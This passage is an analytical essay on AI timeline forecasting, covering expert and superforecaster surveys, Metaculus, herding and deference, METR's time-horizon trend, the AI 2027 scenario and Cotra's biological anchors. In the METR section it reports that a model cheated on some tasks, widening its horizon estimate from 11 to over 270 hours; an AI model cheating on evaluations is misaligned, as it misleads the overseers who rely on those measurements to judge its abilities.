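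The panel's definition requires a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports that the median expert expected such a system in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

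But those years are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, and the median expert gave that only an 80 per cent chance. Multiplying the experts' conditional figures by 0.8 gives a rough unconditional forecast:

| By year | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Without that assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The experts' even-odds date is therefore in the late 2050s rather than 2050. (This is only approximate, because the median answers to several questions need not describe any one person.)

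This date is later than the 2042 in the AI Impacts survey, which is odd because the survey's standard, high-level machine intelligence, is in most respects more demanding than the panel's already demanding one. It includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people. The panel also began answering more than a year later, after considerable further progress. The two groups contain different experts, and the AI Impacts question assumes that science continues without major disruption, but these differences may not be enough to explain the gap.

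The panel's question also differs in asking when more than half of the panelists will *agree* that AGI exists. The institute needs some way to settle the question, and no outside authority can do it. A panelist who expects AGI in 2035 but thinks her colleagues will take ten years to admit it should therefore answer 2045. She has to forecast average opinion, like the readers choosing faces in Keynes's newspaper contest, although she doesn't have to match what the others say today.

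The panel's first report misdescribed the answers to a question of this kind, which asked what share of panelists would later choose each scenario for AI progress. An expert who feels sure that 23 per cent of the panel will choose the fastest scenario would answer 23 per cent, but that doesn't mean she gives the scenario a 23 per cent chance of happening. After critics pointed out the problem, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

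In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3 per cent said that AGI already existed and another 24.3 per cent expected it within two years. The survey was small, and it used a much easier definition of AGI, a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Still, the respondents can't be said to share a convention about AGI's date, since about a fifth think it has already arrived and others think it is decades away.

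### Benchmarks that arrived early

Panels have also made shorter-term forecasts about AI, some of which can now be checked. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. One question was whether an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, by 2025. Superforecasters gave this a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

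This is an embarrassing miss, but one event can't show that a forecaster is badly calibrated. Someone who gives 2.3 per cent to each of 40 independent events should expect about one of them to happen. A run of such misses would be more serious, but less so than it appears, because forecasts about AI benchmarks aren't independent. A forecaster who underestimates how quickly language models will improve will be wrong about mathematics, programming and reading tests because of that single mistake.

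The 2026 panel had a similar experience when forecasting the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the best system completes at a given success rate. At 80 per cent success, it was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a system that reached 3.1 hours.

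The panelists expected rapid growth, from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months, which means doubling about every seven months. Actual growth was even faster. Their longer forecast is stranger, because the median expert did not expect an 8-hour horizon until 2030. Growing from 3.4 to 8 hours takes about one and a quarter doublings, so the median forecasts together imply that the doubling time would lengthen from seven months to at least two years after 2026.

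They may have had good reasons for this. Growth processes do slow down, as American energy use did after 1973, and METR may have trouble measuring long tasks. A panelist may also have thought a recent burst of progress was partly luck. But if she had no specific reason to expect a slowdown, she may have been pulling her forecast towards present capabilities, as Keynes described. We can't tell from the numbers alone whether a forecaster is anchored on the present or ordinarily cautious about exponential growth.

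AI researchers haven't always underestimated progress, either. AI Impacts asked about 18 tasks in 2016 and again in 2022 and 2023, and the later respondents gave later dates for 15 of them. Judged by the later answers, the 2016 respondents were too optimistic about most of those tasks, even though the expected date for all tasks taken together had moved closer by 2023.

### Metaculus

Since 2020, Metaculus has asked its users when someone will announce the first general AI system, defined by specific tests that include one involving robotics. Around 2020, users forecast that this was roughly 50 years away. The median year was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025, according to Grace and her colleagues. By 26 July 2026 it had moved later, to October 2032, based on about 1,900 forecasters, according to Metaculus's list of questions on AGI. The same list gave August 2028 for a "weakly general" system,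 which has to pass easier tests.

If both figures are for the same question, the forecast for general AI was about six years away in both 2025 and 2026. Metaculus users may have pushed back the date they expected, perhaps because they thought progress had been disappointing. But the forecast could also have stayed at six years because their estimate of the yearly chance was constant. A forecaster who gives general AI an 11 per cent chance of arriving each year will say "about six years" every year until it arrives. The earlier fall from 50 years to six is more informative, because users must have changed their minds about the yearly chance.

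Herding is easier on Metaculus than in a mailed survey because users can normally see the community's forecast before they submit their own. That forecast is a median that gives more weight to recent predictions, so it may change because people changed their minds, new users joined, or old users stopped updating.

### Are AI experts copying one another?

The wide spread of answers is the best evidence against simple copying. In the first report on the institute's panel, Karger, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, divided the variation in experts' forecasts into two parts:

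$$\text{total variance} = \text{average variance within each expert's forecast} + \text{variance between experts}.$$

They found that the experts' own uncertainty and the disagreement between experts each made up about half of the total variance across all the questions. Suppose half of the experts centre their forecasts on 2035 and half on 2065, and each gives a standard deviation of 15 years. Both parts are then 225, so the total variance is 450 and the combined forecast has a standard deviation of about 21 years. If the experts had all copied one another and centred their forecasts on 2050, the disagreement part would be zero, but real experts are far from agreeing that closely.

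This rules out wholesale copying but not a moderate pull towards prevailing opinion. In the earlier example from Morris and Shin's game, a fairly strong wish to conform reduced the spread of forecasts from 10 years to 7. An observer who saw only the 7-year spread could not tell that it had been reduced. Similarly, nobody knows how far apart AI researchers' predictions would be if the researchers had never read each other's.

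Many surveyed AI researchers may not know what the prevailing opinion is. In 2023 AI Impacts asked respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of high-level machine intelligence. Forty-four per cent said "not much" and 10 per cent said "a lot". Their forecasts varied so widely that many of those who thought they were typical must have been wrong. A researcher can't accurately copy a consensus she has misjudged, though she might still conform to the few colleagues she talks to.

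Forecasts appear to vary with where researchers studied and where they work. In 2023, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than other researchers did. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Academics were more sceptical than people at the leading AI companies that AI could set off explosive growth by automating AI research. People in each group may pick up their colleagues' opinions. But company researchers also see unreleased systems, and people who already expect explosive growth may be more likely to join those companies.

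The revisions are harder to interpret than the spread. Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, the AI Impacts date for all tasks moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. In that time, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, which were new evidence of what AI could do. Two widely signed public letters also warned about the dangers of AI, and these were partly evidence of what other experts thought. A respondent who chose an earlier date could have been responding to either kind of evidence.

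The surveys in both years also asked about 32 specific tasks, and the forecast dates for these moved only one year earlier on average. Eleven of them moved later. Respondents expected most of these tasks within about ten years, so a cut in proportion to the one for all tasks would have been about three years. This makes a change of mood more plausible, because if researchers had updated mainly on learning what AI systems could do, one might expect the dates for concrete tasks to have moved more. But ChatGPT can do many different things, so it may have taught people more about machines doing *every* task than about machines doing a specific task such as folding laundry.

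A new consensus could also have too much influence because it seems to come from several sources. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, and argue that agreement between independent methods strengthens the signal. It does if the methods are independent, but the people who answer surveys, use Metaculus and build the models read many of the same announcements and each other's work. If their errors are strongly correlated, the three methods together may provide little more evidence than one.

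### What would settle it

Two kinds of data would help most. The first is answers from the same people before and after they see what others think. The institute's 2022 tournament had this design, with participants forecasting alone first and then arguing in teams. Hadshar, in an account written with the institute, describes four stages of deliberation and incentives both to be accurate and to give persuasive reasons.

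Participants in the tournament mostly kept their views. By the end, the median superforecaster still gave AI a 0.38 per cent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3 per cent. If participants had mainly wanted to agree, they would have narrowed this eightfold gap over the four months. This is decent evidence against strong conformity among people who have to defend their forecasts to strangers, but it concerns extinction rather than dates, and superforecasters' reputation for accuracy may make them less inclined to defer.

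In late 2025, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a three-round Delphi study in which 272 experts rated AI risks. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) reports the panel's conclusions. The study could provide a second test for copying if someone compared the first-round answers with the last to see whether the experts moved towards good arguments or just towards the middle.

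AI Impacts could run a simple version of this experiment. Its invitations already link to earlier surveys, so some respondents may have seen the previous date before giving their own. If it randomly showed a third of respondents the 2042 figure, a third the 2061 figure from 2016 and a third nothing, it could measure how much each figure shifted the answers. Respondents who are learning from other researchers should give little weight to the 2016 result, which has been out of date for years, but those who just want a respectable number to follow might still move towards it.

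Repeated answers from the same people would also be useful. Each AI Impacts survey draws a new set of respondents, so a change in the forecast date can come partly from a change in who replied. In 2023, the group found that researchers from the two original conferences answered much like those from the four new venues. This suggests that adding venues had little effect on the results, but it doesn't show whether individuals changed their answers.

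The institute's panel follows the same people over time. In its first survey in 2025 and again in 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters rated how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is comparable to credit cards, 8 to electricity and 9 to agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. But 15 per cent of participants raised their rating by more than a point and 11 per cent lowered theirs by more than a point, so people who saw the same nine months of news drew different conclusions.

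Opinion did become more concentrated in one respect, as the share of these experts who thought level 8 the most likely outcome rose from 38 to 53 per cent. They may have been converging on a conventional answer, since the institute publishes its results and panelists can read them, or they may have watched AI improve for nine months and decided that it was more like electricity than credit cards. The panel first asked about AGI in 2026, so it has no earlier answers to compare with the 2050 date. If it asks the same people again and shows only half of them the old result first, it can tell how much of any change comes from having seen it.

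## AI forecasts that extend recent trends

The forecasters on the 2026 panel expected growth in METR's time horizon to slow. Others extend its recent growth to predict when AI will complete projects that take a person weeks or months. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called the measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

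### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The steps below come from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its page of running results:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can score automatically.
2. It pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it relies on estimates.
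3. An AI system attempts each task six times.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the system's chance of success from the human time, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent.

The curve is logistic in the logarithm of time:

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{b}}.$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs for the task, $h$ is the 50 per cent horizon, and $b$ measures how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. In August 2025, METR first estimated GPT-5's horizons as 137 minutes at 50 per cent success and 25 minutes at 80 per cent. These estimates imply that $b$ is about 0.8, so GPT-5 should succeed on 36 per cent of tasks twice as long as its 50 per cent horizon.

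Even for an AI with a two-hour horizon, the chance of success varies widely among two-hour tasks. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works, which is usually several times faster than a person on tasks it can do. The people used for comparison are new to the project, like freelancers, so someone who knew the code would often need less time.

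The time a task takes a person may predict whether an AI agent can complete it because long tasks require many steps in a row. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) suggests that AI agents often struggle more with stringing steps together than with any single step.

### From a doubling time to a date

METR estimates the doubling time by plotting the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitting a straight line. A rough estimate can be made from just two models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, had a horizon of 320 minutes. That is 2.4 doublings, or one every 113 days.

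A forecast that extends a recent trend depends on the period used to measure the trend. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that the length of tasks AI models can complete had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024.

As an illustration, suppose a forecaster wants to know when the horizon will reach 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. She starts from 12 hours, roughly METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026. The horizon has to double $\log_2(167/12) = 3.8$ times:

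| Data she uses | Doubling time | Wait | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 11 months | early 2027 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 16 months | mid-2027 |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 25 months | early 2028 |

She has assumed a constant growth rate each time, but the longest wait is more than twice the shortest. This could matter in practice because Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments set triggers for rethinking their plans, such as an AI system completing software projects that last several weeks.

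The long window contains more evidence, but some of it concerns models that companies built very differently. The short window contains little evidence, since METR's January estimates covered only 14 models, 11 of which had led the field. Under the error formula for extended trends in the section on long-run forecasts, when two years of data are used to forecast two years ahead, half of the variance in the forecast error comes from not knowing the present trend.

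The starting point is uncertain too. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. At 131 days per doubling, reaching 167 hours would take 21 months from the bottom of that range and 6 months from the top. Forecasters can reduce this uncertainty by starting from the fitted line instead of the latest model, but the line is also based on a few noisy measurements.

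### Trouble at the top of the scale

Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks were ones that take people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of those and used estimates for the other 26. Since May 2026 it has warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while an early GPT-4 version's fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. The doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131, although the models hadn't changed. METR thinks the new tasks are better, but says they probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

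In March 2026 METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. That is a small error, equal to about a month of progress at the fastest doubling time of 89 days. Cheating is a much bigger problem. METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored the attempts in which the model had cheated. Those figures are 4.6 doublings apart, which is over a year of progress even at the fastest rate.

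If METR's human times are all too long by the same factor, every model's time horizon is too long by that factor, but the doubling time stays the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for uncertain human times and for people's failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more capable people, which would affect the doubling time.

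A tenfold increase in the time a task takes people may not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for the models, but that difficulty rose steadily outside that range. So extending a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours. Leading models crossed the easier range around 2024, and this may partly explain why the trend since then looks so steep. It can't be the whole explanation, because the horizon rose from one hour to more than five during 2025, when the models were already past that range.

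Lewis (2026) objects more broadly in *General capability* that no measure of AI has a unit that always stands for the same amount of improvement, whereas a degree Celsius is always the same amount of warming. Claims that AI is "improving exponentially" therefore depend on the measure. This seems right, but it applies less to a forecast that AI will complete a month-long software task by 2028, because that forecast is about tasks and doesn't require a general unit of capability.

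METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They add in the rest of the title that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the models did worse on work that called for judgement. For example, when METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

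### AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027, and soon far surpasses people at almost everything. The team, which included the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and the forecaster Eli Lifland, chose 2027 as roughly the most likely year, though their median forecasts were later.

One of the models behind the scenario extended METR's trend until AI could code better than the best human programmers. The forecasters took the current horizon and growth rate from METR's data, but they had to judge for themselves how long a horizon such a system would need, how much harder real projects are than METR's tasks, and whether growth would speed up.

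The last of these choices makes a large difference. The authors gave considerable weight to a version in which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. They argued that someone who can run a one-year project needs few new skills to run a two-year one. If the first doubling takes $T$ days, then all the doublings together take

$$T(1+0.9+0.9^2+\dots) = 10T.$$

If the first doubling takes 131 days, the horizon becomes infinite in about three and a half years, whatever its starting length. It would grow from 12 hours to 2,000 hours, a working year, in 23 months, compared with 32 months if every doubling took 131 days. The assumption of shrinking doubling times wasn't needed to fit METR's data. When METR compared several curves in March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, which also reaches infinity at a finite date.

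In December 2025 the authors explained in a note added to *AI 2027* that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement, which they thought was unavoidable because there wasn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively. Readers can easily mistake the forecast for a calculation when they see a curve on a chart. Kokotajlo has said in an interview that there may be a 30 or 40 per cent chance that the current approach to AI runs out of progress within a few years.

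The authors have since moved their dates in both directions. At the end of 2025 they published a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than the old one did. In April 2026 Kokotajlo, Lifland and a colleague moved their forecasts earlier, and put METR's doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. The 2026 revision is what one would expect from people who extend a trend, since the measured growth had been faster. The 2025 revision is more surprising, because it came after a year in which the horizon had grown faster than its long-run average. The authors made it mostly because they now assumed that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated, and the trend doesn't measure that effect.

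Commenters in a forum thread (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*) noted in August 2025 that the scenario's accelerating curve implied an 80 per cent horizon of four hours by the end of that year, while GPT-5 had reached 25 minutes. The scenario's authors graded their own forecast in early 2026 and estimated that the progress they could measure had been roughly 65 per cent as fast as the scenario predicted. At that rate, an event that the scenario places 20 months after publication would happen after 31 months.

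### Reliability and real work

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of AI companies' claims, objects that METR's headline time horizon requires success only half the time. Few employers would accept that rate from a programmer. On METR's first figures for GPT-5, requiring 80 per cent success shortened the horizon from 137 minutes to 25. If the fitted curve holds at higher success rates, requiring 99 per cent would shorten it to about half a minute. METR doesn't report a 99 per cent horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

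METR replies that the 50 and 80 per cent horizons have grown at similar rates. If that continues, requiring a higher success rate delays each milestone by a fixed time. At 131 days per doubling, the delay would be about ten months for 80 per cent and nearly three years for 99 per cent. Marcus's objection is therefore a strong reason not to use the 50 per cent line to predict when AI will replace programmers, but it doesn't imply that progress will stop.

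The energy and technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the gap is larger than that and growing. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI to estimate that AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations of METR's measure gave horizons 33 and 41 times as long. Naam says that tests with automatic scoring naturally favour clear-cut tasks, and he doesn't accuse METR of carelessness.

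Even a gap of 33 times is only five doublings, or about 22 months at 131 days each, if real work improves as fast as the test scores. Naam says it doesn't. OpenAI's data partly support him. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents' success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March 2026 to 46 per cent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Treating these as three-hour and six-hour tasks, and drawing METR's curve through the two points for each month, gives a rough estimate of the horizons:

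| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54 minutes | 141 minutes | about 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 17 minutes | about 19 months |

These figures are crude, especially those in the second row, which extend the curve to tasks much shorter than the ones in the data. But they suggest that both sides may be partly right. The agents were getting better at long tasks almost as fast as METR's trend implies, while remaining unreliable at short ones. If so, the two horizons are not growing in parallel in real research, and the delay from applying a stricter standard would grow over time.

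OpenAI's researchers may also have changed what they asked the agents to do, a possibility the company warned about, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). If researchers assign harder problems as the models improve, progress will look slower than it is.

Two other findings lend some support to Naam's view of the present level, though not to his view of the growth rate. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that led Epoch's index of AI capability. METR found that AI agents score substantially lower when people judge their work as a whole than when automatic tests do.

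The trend seems to extend beyond programming. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential growth in other kinds of task, including self-driving and computer use. The time horizons were very different, though, so a date calculated for software may be wrong by years for another job.

### Reasons the trend might bend

*METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027. Its argument is about reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts problems and learns from which attempts succeed. Companies could at first increase this training very quickly because it used a small part of their computing power. If it used 1 per cent of a training budget, for example, a company could increase it tenfold, and then nearly tenfold again, without spending much more in total. After that, reinforcement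 learning could grow only as fast as the budget. The philosopher Toby Ord also expects appreciable slowing from 2027, and has argued that recent gains depended on increases in computing that companies can't sustain.

These are arguments about a cause, like the one about air conditioners in Sacramento, and they could be right even though no slowdown has appeared. METR doesn't fit an S-curve to its data because it has seen no sign of growth levelling off, and the early part of an S-curve looks exponential. If the curve were fitted to that part alone, tiny changes in the data would move the predicted ceiling enormously. This uncertainty is a good reason not to calculate a ceiling, but it isn't evidence that growth has no ceiling.

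AI could also speed up its own development. METR examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes METR's conclusions. By Anthropic's own index, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, but called that number very uncertain. If both estimates are right, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help.

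Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads this as several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) In the same month, Naam put reality far behind the scenario, but he was looking at how long a task an AI could finish by itself, while Mowshowitz was looking at how fast one company's models were improving. AI can speed up research without being able to do a long project alone, and Anthropic's staff told METR that they mostly use it as an assistant.

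Naam also doubts how much of the acceleration came from AI. Anthropic had been behind its rivals, so some of its faster progress was catching up. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the explanation. Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful.

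The field as a whole has sped up much less, if at all. Epoch calculates that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI calculated a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Naam mentions a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80 per cent horizon, which would mean that the doubling time fell from 4.3 months to 3.7. This is neither the slowdown that Ord expects nor the explosive growth in *AI 2027*, although either could still come in 2027.

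### Trends against intuition

People who extend trends can point to a good record against expert intuition on AI. According to a 2013 article from MIRI, an AI research institute, David Levy asked 43 participants in the World Computer Chess Championship in 1989 when a program would beat the human world champion. Only one chose the right year, 1997. Thirteen chose an earlier year, 28 chose a later one, and one said "never". Chess programs had improved steadily for two decades, and forecasters who extended that trend, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, were almost exactly right.

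Chess is only one case, and it may make extending trends look more reliable than it usually is. The MIRI article describes most software trends as irregular, with chess as a possible exception.

METR's trend has now had a short test of its own. In March 2025 its main estimate was a doubling every seven months, but it had also noted that growth might have quickened to a doubling every four. The table starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of one hour in February 2025 and shows what a forecaster would have predicted for three later models, in hours:

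| Model | No change | Seven-month doubling | Four-month doubling | METR's estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 1 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 3.6 (2.0–8.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 1 | 2.4 | 4.7 | 5.3 (2.8–12) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 1 | 3.1 | 7.1 | 12 (5.3–66) |

The no-change forecast did worst. Each time, the seven-month trend was too slow and the four-month trend fell within METR's interval. The three results are not independent, because METR used the same tasks for all of them. The starting figure could have been from about half an hour to an hour and three quarters. The test also covered only a year, which is short for a method that people use to predict the 2030s.

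In 2025, departing from the trend did not always make forecasts more accurate. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen reasonably good arguments for a sudden jump, perhaps to an eight-hour time horizon by August. The jump didn't happen. In November, METR judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, was on trend.

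In 2026, forecasters more often expected too little progress than too much. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast in January that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, slightly above the long-run trend. Seven weeks later, when Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, Cotra called her forecasts for software much too conservative. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a bigger miss, on questions that a model must answer without first writing out its reasoning. Researchers had used data up to April 2026 to predict a horizon of 30 minutes by the end of the decade. A few months later, they estimated that GPT-6 Astra's horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes, though this was close to the limit of what their test could measure.

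### How much of this is Keynes's first technique?

Unlike the people Keynes criticised, someone who extends METR's trend has looked at the past and made a prediction that later measurements could have contradicted. This method has been modestly tested, on METR's own measure and over about a year. It predicted better than assuming no change, which is the closest match to what Keynes described, and its errors were mostly underestimates of how fast AI would improve.

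In 2013, the MIRI article set two conditions for using a trend in some measure to forecast when general AI will arrive: progress on the measure has to be predictable, and reaching some level of it has to be strong evidence that general AI has arrived. Chess ratings met the first condition but not the second, since the program that beat the world champion could do little else. The time horizon has met the first condition fairly well so far. For the second, *AI 2027* had to rely on judgement to choose a level, and nobody has yet been able to check whether that level is right.

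Keynes's criticism applies most directly to the choice of window. A forecaster who uses the 89-day doubling time only because it is the latest assumes the present is a good guide to the future without asking why. She has a better case if she thinks growth sped up because companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning from 2024. But then she should expect growth to slow again when that training can no longer expand faster than the rest of the budget.

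## Deference and market prices in AI forecasting

Most people who have an AI timeline probably never built a model or fitted a trend to get it. They defer, which means adopting another person's estimate because of who holds it, without checking the reasons. That may be the best they can do, but it is close to Keynes's second technique, trusting existing opinion. Market prices are another form of existing opinion, and some economists have tried to infer AI timelines from them.

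### Whose timelines people use

In October 2022, 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong, two websites where people discuss AI risk, said whose AI timelines they deferred to most, second-most and third-most. *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke and McCaffary, 2023) reports that the two most common answers were the respondents' own independent impressions and Ajeya Cotra, who then worked at Open Philanthropy. Both came up at least twice as often as any other answer. The next most common were Daniel Kokotajlo; Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher; Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI; and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy.

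The survey is weak evidence. Anyone could answer, and people with strong views may have been more likely to do so. Someone who gave Cotra's view 90 per cent of the weight could have filled in the form the same way as someone who gave it 40 per cent. Some respondents may also have exaggerated their independence, since having your own view sounds better than borrowing one. The survey took place the month before ChatGPT came out, so it is a poor guide to whom people follow in 2026.

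Still, it suggests that for these users "existing opinion" meant a few named people rather than most AI researchers. One commenter had expected more of them to name Metaculus or the AI Impacts surveys. Another noted that Epoch gave more weight to Metaculus and less to Cotra, so other groups may defer differently.

The survey grew out of a worry that Sam Clarke described in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022). He suspected that people were treating each other's timelines as independent impressions when all their knowledge came from "the same (e.g.) ten people". This would make them too confident and lead groups of friends to settle on similar dates without good reason. If ten people all got 2040 from one source, their forecasts should count as one, but a listener can't tell this from the dates alone.

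Clarke's figure of ten was a guess, and the survey couldn't confirm it. Respondents who named someone further down the list may have been following Cotra indirectly, which would mean there were fewer independent sources than it seems. But many respondents named themselves, and some of them had presumably done real work on the question.

### Biological anchors

Cotra's influence came largely from one report. Open Philanthropy, which Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* describes as probably holding most of the money in AI safety, asked her in 2020 to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. Her method had three steps:

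1. Estimate how much computation it would take to train such an AI with the methods of 2020. She took a weighted average of several guesses from biology, such as the computation a human brain does, or the computation all animal brains did over the course of evolution.
2. Forecast how fast the available computation would grow, as companies spent more, chips got cheaper and better algorithms made each operation count for more.
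3. Find the date when the available computation overtakes the requirement.

Cotra's 2020 forecast gave transformative AI, meaning AI that drastically changes the world, a probability of about 15 per cent by 2036 and a median date of about 2050. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* recalls that these figures were close to her overall opinion at the time. By August 2022 she had moved to 35 per cent by 2036 and a median of 2040. She had concluded that automating AI research might be enough to bring about the wider transformation, and that a dollar in 2020 had bought nearly ten times as much useful computation as she had assumed. Someone who had adopted the 2050 date without knowing the reasoning behind it could not have made either correction.

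The larger mistake came out later. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that Cotra's forecast implied that effective computation would grow 3.6-fold a year, while Epoch's figures put the growth at 10.7-fold. If AI had twelve powers of ten to cover, the wait would be

$$\frac{12}{\log_{10}3.6}=22\text{ years}\quad\text{or}\quad\frac{12}{\log_{10}10.7}=12\text{ years}.$$

Most of the difference came from algorithms, which improved by about 200 per cent a year rather than the 30 per cent Cotra expected. She had written in the report that she spent the least time on this part, and she relied mainly on one paper about image recognition. When John Crox put newer figures into a later version of the model in 2025, its median moved from 2043 to 2030.

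Transformative AI hasn't arrived on most definitions, so Cotra's date of 2050 could still turn out to be right. But the growth rate in the model has already proved wrong, and everyone who deferred to Cotra inherited that error. A few people who read the model instead of just adopting its date did better. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that the forecast for algorithms had little support, and in 2022 the researcher Marius Hobbhahn, with two more years of data, guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra had forecast.

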